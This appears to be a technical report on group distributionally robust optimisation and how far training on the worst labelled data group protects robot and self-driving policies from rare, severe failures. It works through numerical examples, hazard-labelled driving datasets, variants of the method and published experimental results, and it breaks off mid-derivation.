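# Group distributionally robust optimisation and rare failures in deployed robots

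## Average loss, worst-group loss and rare failures

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model on data that fall into known groups, such as drives in different weather. Ordinary training minimises the model's average error over all the data, whereas group DRO minimises the error on whichever group the model handles worst. Machine-learning researchers developed the method mainly on images and text, and roboticists have since adopted it. For example, *ProMix* (2026), a method for combining robot datasets, applies group DRO to the domains that make up a robot's training data.

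The difference between average and worst-group loss matters in robotics because of safety. A warehouse arm or a self-driving car works in ordinary conditions almost all the time, so its average loss mostly reflects those conditions. Its dangerous mistakes may happen in the rare conditions that make up the rest.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, describes the loop in which a robot acts. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and new measurements inform the next choice. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In much recent work it is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters.

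The simplest way to set those parameters is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the actions shown in demonstrations. In the procedure described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), engineers first collect demonstrations, often from a human operator, and store them as pairs of a state and the action the operator took in it. They then choose a form for the policy and a loss function, which measures the discrepancy between the predicted and demonstrated actions. Finally, they adjust the parameters to make the loss over the demonstrations as low as they can. With squared error as the loss, a policy that steers 2 degrees where the driver steered 5 has a loss of 9 on that pair.

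The loss measures only prediction error. A robot told to wash a cup succeeds if the cup ends up clean, and a plausible sequence of actions can still leave it dirty. Small prediction errors can also add up over a run and lead the robot into states that the demonstrations never covered.

### How a low average can go with a high loss

Ordinary training has a formal name, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the *n* training pairs:

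$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here *x* is an observation, *y* is the demonstrated action and ℓ is the loss. Each pair has the same weight, 1/*n*, so a condition influences the result in proportion to its number of pairs.

Suppose 90% of a car's training data come from clear days, 9% from rain and 1% from fog at night, and engineers must choose between two models.

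| Condition | Share of data | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Night fog | 1% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Average loss | | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Worst-group loss | | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Model A's average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 3.0 = 0.147. Its worst-group loss, the average loss in the group where it does worst, is 3.0, about twenty times the overall average. Model B halves the loss in fog but raises the loss on clear days by 0.02. ERM still selects model A, because 0.147 is less than model B's average of 0.150. At these proportions, reducing the fog loss by 1 lowers the average only as much as reducing the clear-day loss by about 0.011.

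The example assumes that improving the network in fog makes it worse in other conditions. Without that trade-off, the improvement would also lower the average loss, and ERM would favour it. The trade-off arises when conditions compete for the network's capacity or for training time.

*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) shows that, in general, if the average loss is *L* and a behaviour makes up a fraction ρ of the data, the loss on that behaviour can be as high as *L*/ρ, when all the error comes from that behaviour. With an average loss of 0.147, the clear-day loss therefore cannot exceed 0.163, but the fog loss could be as high as 14.7.

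Later experiments tested unbalanced data on a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset held 21 demonstrations for each region, while the unbalanced ones held 9 for one region and 27 for each of the other two. Over ten training runs per dataset, success in the under-represented region was significantly lower than with balanced data, whichever region it was. A second task, with a drawer and a slider, gave the same result when one behaviour's share fell from 15 of the 30 demonstrations to 10. Because the total stayed fixed, the rarer behaviour had fewer examples as well as a smaller share, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Giving the behaviours equal weight in training raised success in both tasks, which suggests that share matters in its own right. The imbalances were also mild, since the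 rarer behaviour still made up a seventh of the data in the first task and a third in the second.

Image classifiers can have a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one over land. A network trained by ERM classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In both cases the network had classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups, so a low training loss on a rare group does not guarantee good performance on new images from that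 group.

Driving data are far more unbalanced than any of this. Liu and Feng (2024) report in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data cope with ratios up to about a thousand. Such rarity makes training difficult partly because each step uses a batch of examples to estimate how to change the parameters. With batches of 256, a one-in-a-million event turns up about once in 3,900 steps. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of these estimates can grow in proportion to the event's rarity, assuming that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the estimate on average. That assumption fits behaviour cloning poorly, because the model has much to learn from ordinary driving. Liu and Feng also observe that the better a car drives, the fewer dangerous events its records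 contain for training the next model.

### A minimum over models of a maximum over distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) changes what training minimises. A distribution specifies which cases occur and how often. ERM works with one distribution, that of the training data. DRO works with a whole collection 𝒬 of them, the uncertainty set, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

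The inner part of the formula gives a model's highest expected loss across the distributions in the set. The outer part selects the model for which that loss is lowest.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It places DRO between stochastic programming and robust optimisation. Stochastic programming minimises the expected loss under a single distribution, which the planner has to know. Robust optimisation prepares for the worst outcome the planner considers possible, which can make its decisions overly conservative. For a robot, it might build the whole policy around one very unusual camera frame. DRO still averages the loss, so one bad frame counts only as much as the distributions in the set allow.

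The result of DRO depends on the uncertainty set. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO reduces to ERM. If the set is very broad, DRO may optimise the model for distributions that will never occur and make it perform worse on those that will.

Group DRO takes as its uncertainty set all mixtures of predefined groups. A mixture gives each group *g* a weight *q*<sub>g</sub>, where the weights are at least zero and add up to one. If *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the model's expected loss on group *g*, its expected loss on the mixture is the weighted average Σ *q*<sub>g</sub>*L*<sub>g</sub>(θ). A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when the largest has all the weight. So the search over infinitely many mixtures reduces to a comparison of the groups:

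$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

For model A, the weights 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 give a weighted average loss of 0.147, equal weights give 1.13, and putting all the weight on fog gives 3.0, the highest of any mixture. Sagawa and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear programming. The optimum lies at a vertex, and the vertices here are the mixtures that contain only one group.

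The reduction holds for a fixed model, but training keeps changing the model. Once the fog loss falls below the rain loss, rain becomes the worst group. Group DRO therefore differs from training on fog alone, and several groups may tie for worst when the worst-group loss is as low as it can get.

Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example carries a group label. The designer defines the groups from prior knowledge of where a model is likely to go wrong, and an algorithm shifts weight towards groups with high loss during training. The model needs no group labels once it is in use. The method can directly target any weakness that somebody has thought to name, but it relies on the examples in a group being typical of that group. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, point out that they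 may not be, because samples are small and conditions drift. For example, fifty foggy drives on one road provide little evidence about driving in fog elsewhere.

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) do not use group labels. Their worst-case distribution can put extra weight, up to a set limit, on any high-loss cases in the data. In one version, this amounts to minimising the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, whatever those cases have in common. If every case in the driving example had exactly its condition's loss, the worst 1% of model A's cases would average 3.0 and the worst 10% would average 0.57. Duchi and Namkoong list autonomous vehicles among the systems in which errors on unusual inputs are serious. In their experiments, the method often lowered the loss on hard cases while moderately raising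 the average loss.

### Tail failures and the meanings of "worst case"

A tail failure, named after the long tail of a probability distribution, is a failure in a condition that is rare in operation and may have severe consequences. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations from dashcam videos, lists such conditions as debris and animals on the road, temporary lane closures, vehicles on the wrong side, and snow or glare. A road work zone can combine several of these, with cones marking a route that differs from the map and a worker with a paddle whose signals take priority over the lane markings.

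Both halves of the definition are necessary. Plenty of rare conditions are harmless, and some are easy even for a model that was never trained on them, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) observes. Severity is also separate from rarity and difficulty. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), a protocol for testing driving systems, scores severity separately from how plausible a condition is and how hard it is to detect. An ordinary prediction loss has no term for severity, so the same steering error has the same loss beside an empty verge as beside a pedestrian. Unless engineers add such a term, DRO directs training to conditions where prediction is poor, which may not be the conditions where a mistake would injure someone.

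For a robot, "worst case" can mean the labelled group in the data with the highest average loss. Group DRO minimises that loss, so its target depends on how someone defined the groups. If one group is "night", a model can do well on average across that group and still do badly on the few wet nights in it.

The worst case can also mean the fraction of observed cases with the highest loss, which Duchi and Namkoong target. This can include failures in a condition such as wet nights, even if no one defined that condition as a group in advance. But the worst-case distribution only reweights cases already in the data. Other versions of DRO allow distributions that include unrecorded cases, but they are harder to compute.

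The worst condition the robot will meet matters most to a passenger or bystander, and the data may hold few or no examples of it. In Hüger's pool of 1,000 urban driving frames, automatic tagging marked two (0.2%) as night scenes, and a random sample of 200 frames included neither. Larger datasets help with conditions that people can foresee, but *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* holds that the driving environment is too open for anyone to anticipate every rare case.

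Even foreseeable changes can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They succeeded in 79% to 97% of standard trials, but in only about 40% to 63% once the testers introduced disturbances such as delayed actions. Results in the standard trials were also a poor predictor of which policy would do best under disturbance. One policy fell from 95% success to 50%, while another fell from 94% to 58%.

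A policy that has learned to drive well in fog may cope better with smoke, which was never in its data, but DRO gives no mathematical guarantee that it will. The rest of this report is about how far training on the worst labelled group, or on the worst fraction of recorded cases, protects a robot in the worst condition it will meet in deployment.

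## Dividing robot data into groups

Group DRO guards against changes in how often the groups occur, but not against changes in the mix of cases inside them. If rain is a group, the training allows for a winter in which rain makes up 60% of driving instead of 9%, but not for heavier rain than the data contain or for a change in a condition not used to define the groups. The user therefore first has to choose how to divide the data.

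### What different divisions protect against

Some labels are already in a robot dataset because its collectors record where they worked, which robot they used and what they asked it to do. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) forms domains from the scenes in one collection and from the source datasets in another. *ProMix* defines each domain as a pairing of a robot and a task. Labelling weather and hazards usually takes extra work.

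| Groups | Change that group DRO guards against | Where the labels come from | Weakness that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | More work in one of the recorded places | Collection records | An object that is hard to grasp in every place |
| Source dataset | Use that resembles one laboratory's data more than the rest | Origin of the file | A rare condition inside a large dataset |
| Robot type | More use of one of the recorded robots | Collection records | A situation that a robot seldom meets |
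| Task | More requests for one of the recorded tasks | Written instructions | An unusual object or starting position |
| Weather or time of day | A wetter season or more night driving | Timestamps, weather records or annotators | Standing water on an otherwise easy wet road |
| Hazard | More frequent encounters with a named hazard | Annotators, or a model with human review | A hazard that nobody named |

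The labels that already come with the data are poor indicators of danger. Grouping by robot type helps a developer who trains one policy for many robots and wants it to work on all of them, but a company whose data come from a single type of arm would have only one group, which makes group DRO the same as ERM. A source dataset combines a laboratory's robot, cameras, operators and tasks, so a high loss on it does not show which of them is the problem.

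A developer could also group data by how often a condition occurs. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios filtered for bad weather, road closures and accidents. The paper also counts night driving as long-tail data, because 88% of the scenarios took place by day, as well as overtaking and lane changes, because most driving is straight ahead or through ordinary turns. Groups based on frequency would treat a routine lane change the same as an accident.

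Hazard labels come closest to what a safety engineer wants, but they take the most work to produce. For *AUTOPILOT VQA* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand dashcam video, annotators labelled more than 600 clips using a form with 28 sub-questions on topics such as weather, lighting, road surface and who was at fault. Labelling in this detail is not feasible for the millions of miles that a fleet records.

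Models can do some of the grouping. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving clips, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort clips into types such as surface hazards, work zones and limited visibility. Under the dataset's instructions, a clip is valuable only if the unusual element clearly changed how the car drove, such as by making it brake or swerve. This rule removes harmless oddities, but it also removes any clip in which the driver missed a hazard and carried on as before.

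### How a large group can mask a rare hazard

Suppose a car's training data include a rain group of 10,000 frames, and 50 of them show a flooded road. The model's loss is 5.0 on the flooded frames and 0.1 on the other 9,950. The average for the group is

$$\frac{50 \times 5.0 + 9{,}950 \times 0.1}{10{,}000} = 0.1245$$

The other group, night, has an average loss of 0.3. Because this is higher than rain's 0.12, group DRO moves weight to night, although the model does far worse on floods than on anything else. For rain to become the worst group, the flood loss would have to exceed 40 or, with the loss still at 5.0, floods would have to make up about 4% of the rain frames instead of 0.5%.

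Group DRO can even produce a higher loss on the flooded frames than ERM does. ERM gives them the same weight as any other frame, but group DRO gives them none when all the weight is on the night group. The rain group, which contains the flooded frames, regains some weight if the night loss falls to its level, but its average loss can still be low while the loss on flooded frames is high. By the bound from Parekh and colleagues, applied within the rain group, an average loss of 0.1245 is compatible with a flood loss as high as 24.9.

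The remedy is to make flooded road its own group. Its average loss is 5.0, the highest of the three, so the weight now shifts to it. But that average comes from only 50 frames. If one of them had a loss of 55 instead of 5, perhaps because of a labelling error, the flood average would rise by 1.0. The same error in the original rain group would have raised that group's average by 0.005.

The 50 flooded frames also gain much more influence over the model. If the night group has 10,000 frames, each frame has a weight of 1/20,000 under ERM. With all the weight on floods, each flooded frame has a weight of 1/50, which is 400 times as much. A large network can lower its loss on so few frames by memorising them. The frames may also not be independent, since a camera that takes ten frames a second produces 50 in five seconds, perhaps on one street.

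Dividing the data more finely creates another problem, because some groups will have few or no frames. Four types of weather, three light levels and twelve hazards make 144 combinations, so 20,000 frames spread evenly would give each about 139. In practice, a few combinations would hold most of the frames and many would be empty, and an empty group has no loss for training to reduce. Hejna and colleagues note that a domain could be as small as a single demonstration, but its loss would then be a poor guide to the loss under any wider condition.

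One way to limit the number of groups is to create them where a shortcut is likely to fail. Sagawa and colleagues did this by grouping bird photographs by both background and type of bird. If they had used background alone, the 56 waterbirds over land would have shared a group with roughly 3,500 landbirds and made up about 1.6% of it. Misclassifying 40% of those waterbirds would then have raised the group's error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

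Driving data may call for similar combinations. A policy might learn to brake for obstacles by copying the car in front, which fails when there isn't one. A group for "obstacle" would consist mostly of cases with a car ahead, whereas a group for "obstacle with no car ahead" would isolate the cases where the shortcut fails. Someone would have to suspect the shortcut before they knew to define the second group.

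### Hazard categories in Waymo's long-tail dataset

The self-driving car company Waymo has published a dataset whose categories could serve as groups. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe 4,021 driving segments for training and testing end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. Each segment has one of 11 tags:

- construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, and vehicles that cut in;
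- manoeuvres on single-lane roads and on multi-lane roads;
- foreign object debris, and special vehicles such as ambulances;
- "spotlight", for specially selected scenes, and "others".

Xu and colleagues found the segments in two stages. Waymo's software had already labelled the driving logs with map features and the positions and predicted movements of road users. The researchers used rules based on those labels, together with a multimodal language model, to select candidates such as a cyclist losing control or a route change forced by a road closure. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles of logs, this automatic stage kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of the candidates, which left roughly 0.03% of the total.

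At a 30% acceptance rate, hazard groups built by the automatic stage alone would consist mostly of ordinary driving. The rate gives no information about hazards the rules missed, because the reviewers looked only at what the rules selected.

The categories are small by the standards of machine learning. The dataset has 2,037 training segments, 479 validation segments and 1,505 test segments. An even split would give each category about 366 segments, 185 of them for training. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories, and the smallest have fewer segments than the even split would give them. Each segment also includes frames that don't show the hazard. If a hazard occupies 3 of a segment's 20 seconds, 85% of the frames under its label show something else. This dilutes the hazard, as in the flood example, but on a smaller scale.

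Using the tags for group DRO requires having them on the training data. Xu and colleagues write that every segment has a tag, but Waymo's release notes mention scenario tags only for the 479 validation segments. The dataset also has no category for routine driving. A developer would have to add one, or training would not account for performance on ordinary roads.

WOD-E2E's mining rules place flooded roads under foreign object debris, along with animals, broken glass, badly worn road surfaces and roadside fires. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a test of AI models on road scenes from Bangladesh, has twelve categories, one of which is waterlogging. Flooded streets could therefore form their own group under *BD-HazardVLM*'s scheme but only a small part of a mixed group under WOD-E2E's. However, *BD-HazardVLM* contains only 500 images, of which 445 show a hazard, so its eleven hazard categories average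 about 40 images each. Both schemes also allow only one category per scene, so a flood at a busy junction may be placed in a different category.

### Wrong or uncertain labels

When labels for the exact condition that matters are unavailable, a developer may have to use a substitute. For example, whether a car's wipers are on is easy to record and can stand in for rain. Sagawa and colleagues tested how much such a substitution reduces performance on their celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men.

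Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and used "wearing lipstick" in its place. They also added four attributes unrelated to the known problem: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. The five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours made 64 groups, and group DRO minimised the worst loss among them. The researchers then measured accuracy on the original four groups of gender and hair colour.

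| Training | Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups |
|---|---|
| ERM | 37.8% |
| Group DRO with 64 inexact groups | 78.9% |
| Group DRO with the exact four groups | 86.7% |

The inexact groups kept about five-sixths of the improvement. This is encouraging for robotics, where perfect labels are rare. But lipstick is closely related to gender, and the dataset has 162,770 training images across the 64 groups. A weaker substitute or a smaller dataset could do much worse. Wiper signals, for example, would miss a road flooded by a burst pipe on a dry day. The experiment also changed the key attribute and added the irrelevant ones at the same time, so it is unclear which change caused the 7.8-point loss.

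Some cases have no clear label at all, such as a road in light drizzle. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let one example belong partly to several groups. If *p*<sub>ig</sub> is the probability that example *i* belongs to group *g*, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on that example, the loss of the group is a weighted average:

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i p_{ig}}$$

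A drizzly frame with a 70% probability of "rain" and a 30% probability of "dry" counts as 0.7 of a frame in the rain group and 0.3 in the dry group. Training minimises the largest of the groups' average losses, plus a correction for small groups. When every probability is 0 or 1, these averages are the same as in ordinary group DRO.

A second model trained on a small labelled sample can supply the probabilities, which greatly reduces the labelling needed. On the celebrity photographs, Ghosal and Li reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 labelled images. Group DRO reached 88.7% with labels on all 182,637 training and validation images. The difference between the two results is within the variation between runs.

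The saving would probably be smaller for rare hazards. The second model had to recognise gender, and both men and women are common in the photographs. Only blond men are rare. In the flood example, the attribute itself is rare, and a random sample of 988 frames from the rain group would include about five floods to learn from.

### Changes inside a group

Even when the group labels are correct, new cases in a group may differ from the recorded ones. Two methods from 2025 allow for this by enlarging the uncertainty set. The groups can still occur in any proportion, and the distribution within each group can also move a limited distance from the training data.

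Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, measure that distance in the network's features, the list of numbers *z*(*x*) that it computes from an input just before its final layer. Their training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; z', y)\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

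where *P*<sub>g</sub> is the distribution of group *g*, *n*<sub>g</sub> is its number of training examples and ε is a setting that the user chooses. At each step the algorithm takes an example and shifts its features in the direction that raises the loss, up to the limit ε<sub>g</sub>. It then uses the raised loss to update the group weights and the network. Small groups get a wider margin because their examples are a less reliable guide. With 50 flooded frames and 9,950 other rain frames, the margin for floods would be about 14 times as wide. Jung, Lee and colleagues, in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*, replace a fixed rule of this kind with an automatic search for the size of the margins.

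Jo and colleagues tested their method, which uses a wider uncertainty set than group DRO, by changing what the rarest group looked like. None of the blond men in the training photographs wore glasses, and all of those in the test photographs did. Without this change, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% for their method and 89.3% for group DRO. With it, accuracy fell to 72.1% and 59.8% respectively. An ordinary difference such as glasses therefore lowered group DRO's accuracy by about 30 points, even though the group's label was correct, and the wider uncertainty set recovered less than half of that loss.

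The method shifts the features of an example but keeps its correct answer. For a robot, this would cover floods that look somewhat different but call for the same action as the demonstration. If the demonstration driver went slowly through shallow water, the method would not prepare the policy for water so deep that the robot should turn back. With a wide margin, it could even train the policy to drive through the deep water.

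Konti and colleagues alter the recorded data instead of the features. For each training example, their algorithm looks for a changed version whose loss is high even after subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the change. It averages the results within each group, then updates the group weights and the model. A large penalty keeps the changes small, which brings the method close to ordinary group DRO.

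They trained models to predict whether people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, with six groups based on race and income. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data had the natural proportions. Their method averaged 61.3% accuracy in the worst group over ten runs, against 56.1% for group DRO and 8.2% for ERM. The gain over group DRO is about as large as the variation between runs, so most of the improvement over ERM came from dividing the data into groups.

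## Training on the worst labelled group

A developer who has settled on groups still needs a training procedure that lowers the highest group loss. Sagawa and colleagues first write this goal in terms of the training data. If group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> examples, its training loss is the average over them, and the method looks for the parameters that minimise the largest of these averages:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \hat{L}_g(\theta), \qquad \hat{L}_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

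The hat on *L* distinguishes a group's training loss from its expected loss on new cases, which can be much higher.

An earlier algorithm for group DRO trained only on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm moves weight between the groups gradually.

### Updating the weights and the model

The algorithm gives each group a weight *q*<sub>g</sub>. The weights start equal and always add up to one. Each step updates the weights and then the model:

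$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \hat{L}_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta_q \hat{L}_h(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

The formula on the left multiplies each weight by the exponential of the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This shifts weight from groups with low losses to groups with high losses. The formula on the right updates the model. The gradient ∇*L*<sub>g</sub> measures how the loss of group *g* responds to each parameter, and a step against it lowers that loss. The algorithm steps against a weighted average of the groups' gradients, so the model improves most on the groups with the most weight. The user sets the step sizes η<sub>q</sub> and η<sub>θ</sub>.

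The left-hand rule is called exponentiated gradient ascent. The slope of the weighted loss Σ *q*<sub>g</sub>*L*<sub>g</sub> with respect to *q*<sub>g</sub> is *L*<sub>g</sub>, so the rule adjusts the weights to raise the weighted loss, while the model update lowers it.

Suppose a driving model has losses of 0.2 on clear days, 0.3 in rain and 1.2 in fog, and that η<sub>q</sub> is 1. One update from equal weights goes as follows:

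| | Clear day | Rain | Fog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | |
| Old weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Exponential of the loss | 1.221 | 1.350 | 3.320 | |
| Old weight × exponential | 0.407 | 0.450 | 1.107 | 1.964 |
| New weight | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 1 |

The fog gradient now has a weight of 0.56. Under ERM, if fog made up 1% of the data, its weight would be 0.01.

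Each update multiplies the previous weight, so a group's weight reflects all of its past losses. If the three losses stayed the same for five updates, fog would have 98% of the weight. If fog's loss then fell to 0.1 while rain's stayed at 0.3, rain would need another 23 updates to overtake fog. Lowering η<sub>q</sub> reduces each change. If η<sub>q</sub> were 0.1 instead of 1, the first update would raise fog's weight only from 0.33 to 0.35.

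A large step size η<sub>q</sub> can be harmful when the groups are small or poorly chosen. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) used existing metadata to group cell images for training vision models. With η<sub>q</sub> at 1.0, the models scored 52.5% with images grouped by cell line, but 42.3% with finer groups based on the laboratory plate.

Computing every group's full loss at each step would be too slow for a large dataset. The practical version picks a group at random, with equal chances, and draws an example from it. It uses the example's loss to update the group's weight, rescales all the weights, and multiplies the example's gradient by the group's weight before updating the model. Sagawa and colleagues used small batches instead of single examples in their experiments. Training took less than 5% longer than ERM for the same number of passes over the data.

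### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex in the parameters. Let *m* be the number of groups and *T* the number of steps. If ε<sub>T</sub> is the amount by which the worst-group loss exceeds its minimum when the parameters are averaged over all *T* steps, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}$$

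The constants are upper limits on the length of the parameter vector (*B*<sub>Θ</sub>), on how steeply the loss can change (*B*<sub>∇</sub>) and on the loss itself (*B*<sub>ℓ</sub>). Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The number of groups affects the step count even more. If all three constants are 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps with 4 groups and about 85 million with 64.

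Better sampling reduces the number of examples needed. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) note that this number grows as *m*² log *m*/ε² in the original analysis, where *m* is the number of groups and ε is the target error. They reduce it to *m* log *m*/ε², which is close to the theoretical minimum. One of their algorithms draws an example from every group at each step, and another draws a single example but chooses its group more carefully.

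A loss is convex if averaging the parameters of two models never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. This holds for linear models with squared error but not for neural networks, so the guarantee does not cover most recent robot policies. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm still behaved well on their networks.

The objective can also work poorly when one group has a high loss that no model could lower, because that group then keeps most of the weight. Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average loss of the *k* worst groups instead. With *k* = 2, the objective in the driving example would be the average of the rain and fog losses, 0.75. Some methods for robot data address the problem by comparing each group's loss with a reference model's loss on that group.

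### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on celebrity photographs (CelebA), sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and their own bird photographs (Waterbirds). The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" or "never", so a network can use these words as a shortcut that works for many pairs.

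| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 56 waterbirds over land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and contains a negation word (0.7%) |

They started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text, and trained them further with ERM or group DRO. They also varied the regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One form was an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The standard λ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and the strong penalties used 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another form was early stopping, which ended training after one pass over the images or three over the sentence pairs.

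The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group, in percent, for ERM and then group DRO.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | No benefit found |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, group DRO performed almost the same as ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. Both methods fitted the training data nearly perfectly, with at least 99% training accuracy even in the worst group. When the loss on every training example is close to zero, every group's average loss is too, so a model that is almost optimal for ERM is also almost optimal for group DRO. The test errors come from the generalisation gap, the difference between loss on new data and loss on training data, which neither objective measures.

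Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement under these conditions, but their Waterbirds result is an exception. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly. Group DRO may have led the network to rely more on features of the birds themselves before the training loss fell to nearly zero.

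Strong regularisation prevents a network from fitting every training example, and under ERM the rare group is the one fitted poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the training images was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also keeps the generalisation gap small, so most of group DRO's advantage carries over to new images. But part of the contrast in the table arises because raising the penalty lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

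Choosing the right amount of regularisation requires labelled examples held out from training. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) lists 133 waterbirds over land in the Waterbirds validation set, more than twice as many as in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues built it that way to get stable comparisons, and they warn that choosing settings would be noisier with a more typical validation set. A robotics team with 50 frames of flooded road for training is unlikely to have another 100 for validation.

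In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much these labels matter on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 14.9 points, even though it still had group labels for training, and ERM's fell by 15.6.

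### Why the weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why reweighted training can produce the same model as ERM. The analysis covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and lowers the weighted loss, including group DRO.

The argument is simplest for a linear model that predicts θ·*x*, has more parameters than training examples and is trained with squared error. The gradient for each example is a multiple of its input *x*, so every training step adds multiples of the training inputs to θ, however the examples are weighted. If no input is a linear combination of the others, training can reach only one θ that fits all the examples exactly.

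For example, let one input be (1, 0, 1) with correct answer 1, let another be (0, 1, 1) with correct answer 0, and start from θ = 0. Training can only reach parameters of the form

$$\theta = a\,(1,0,1) + b\,(0,1,1)$$

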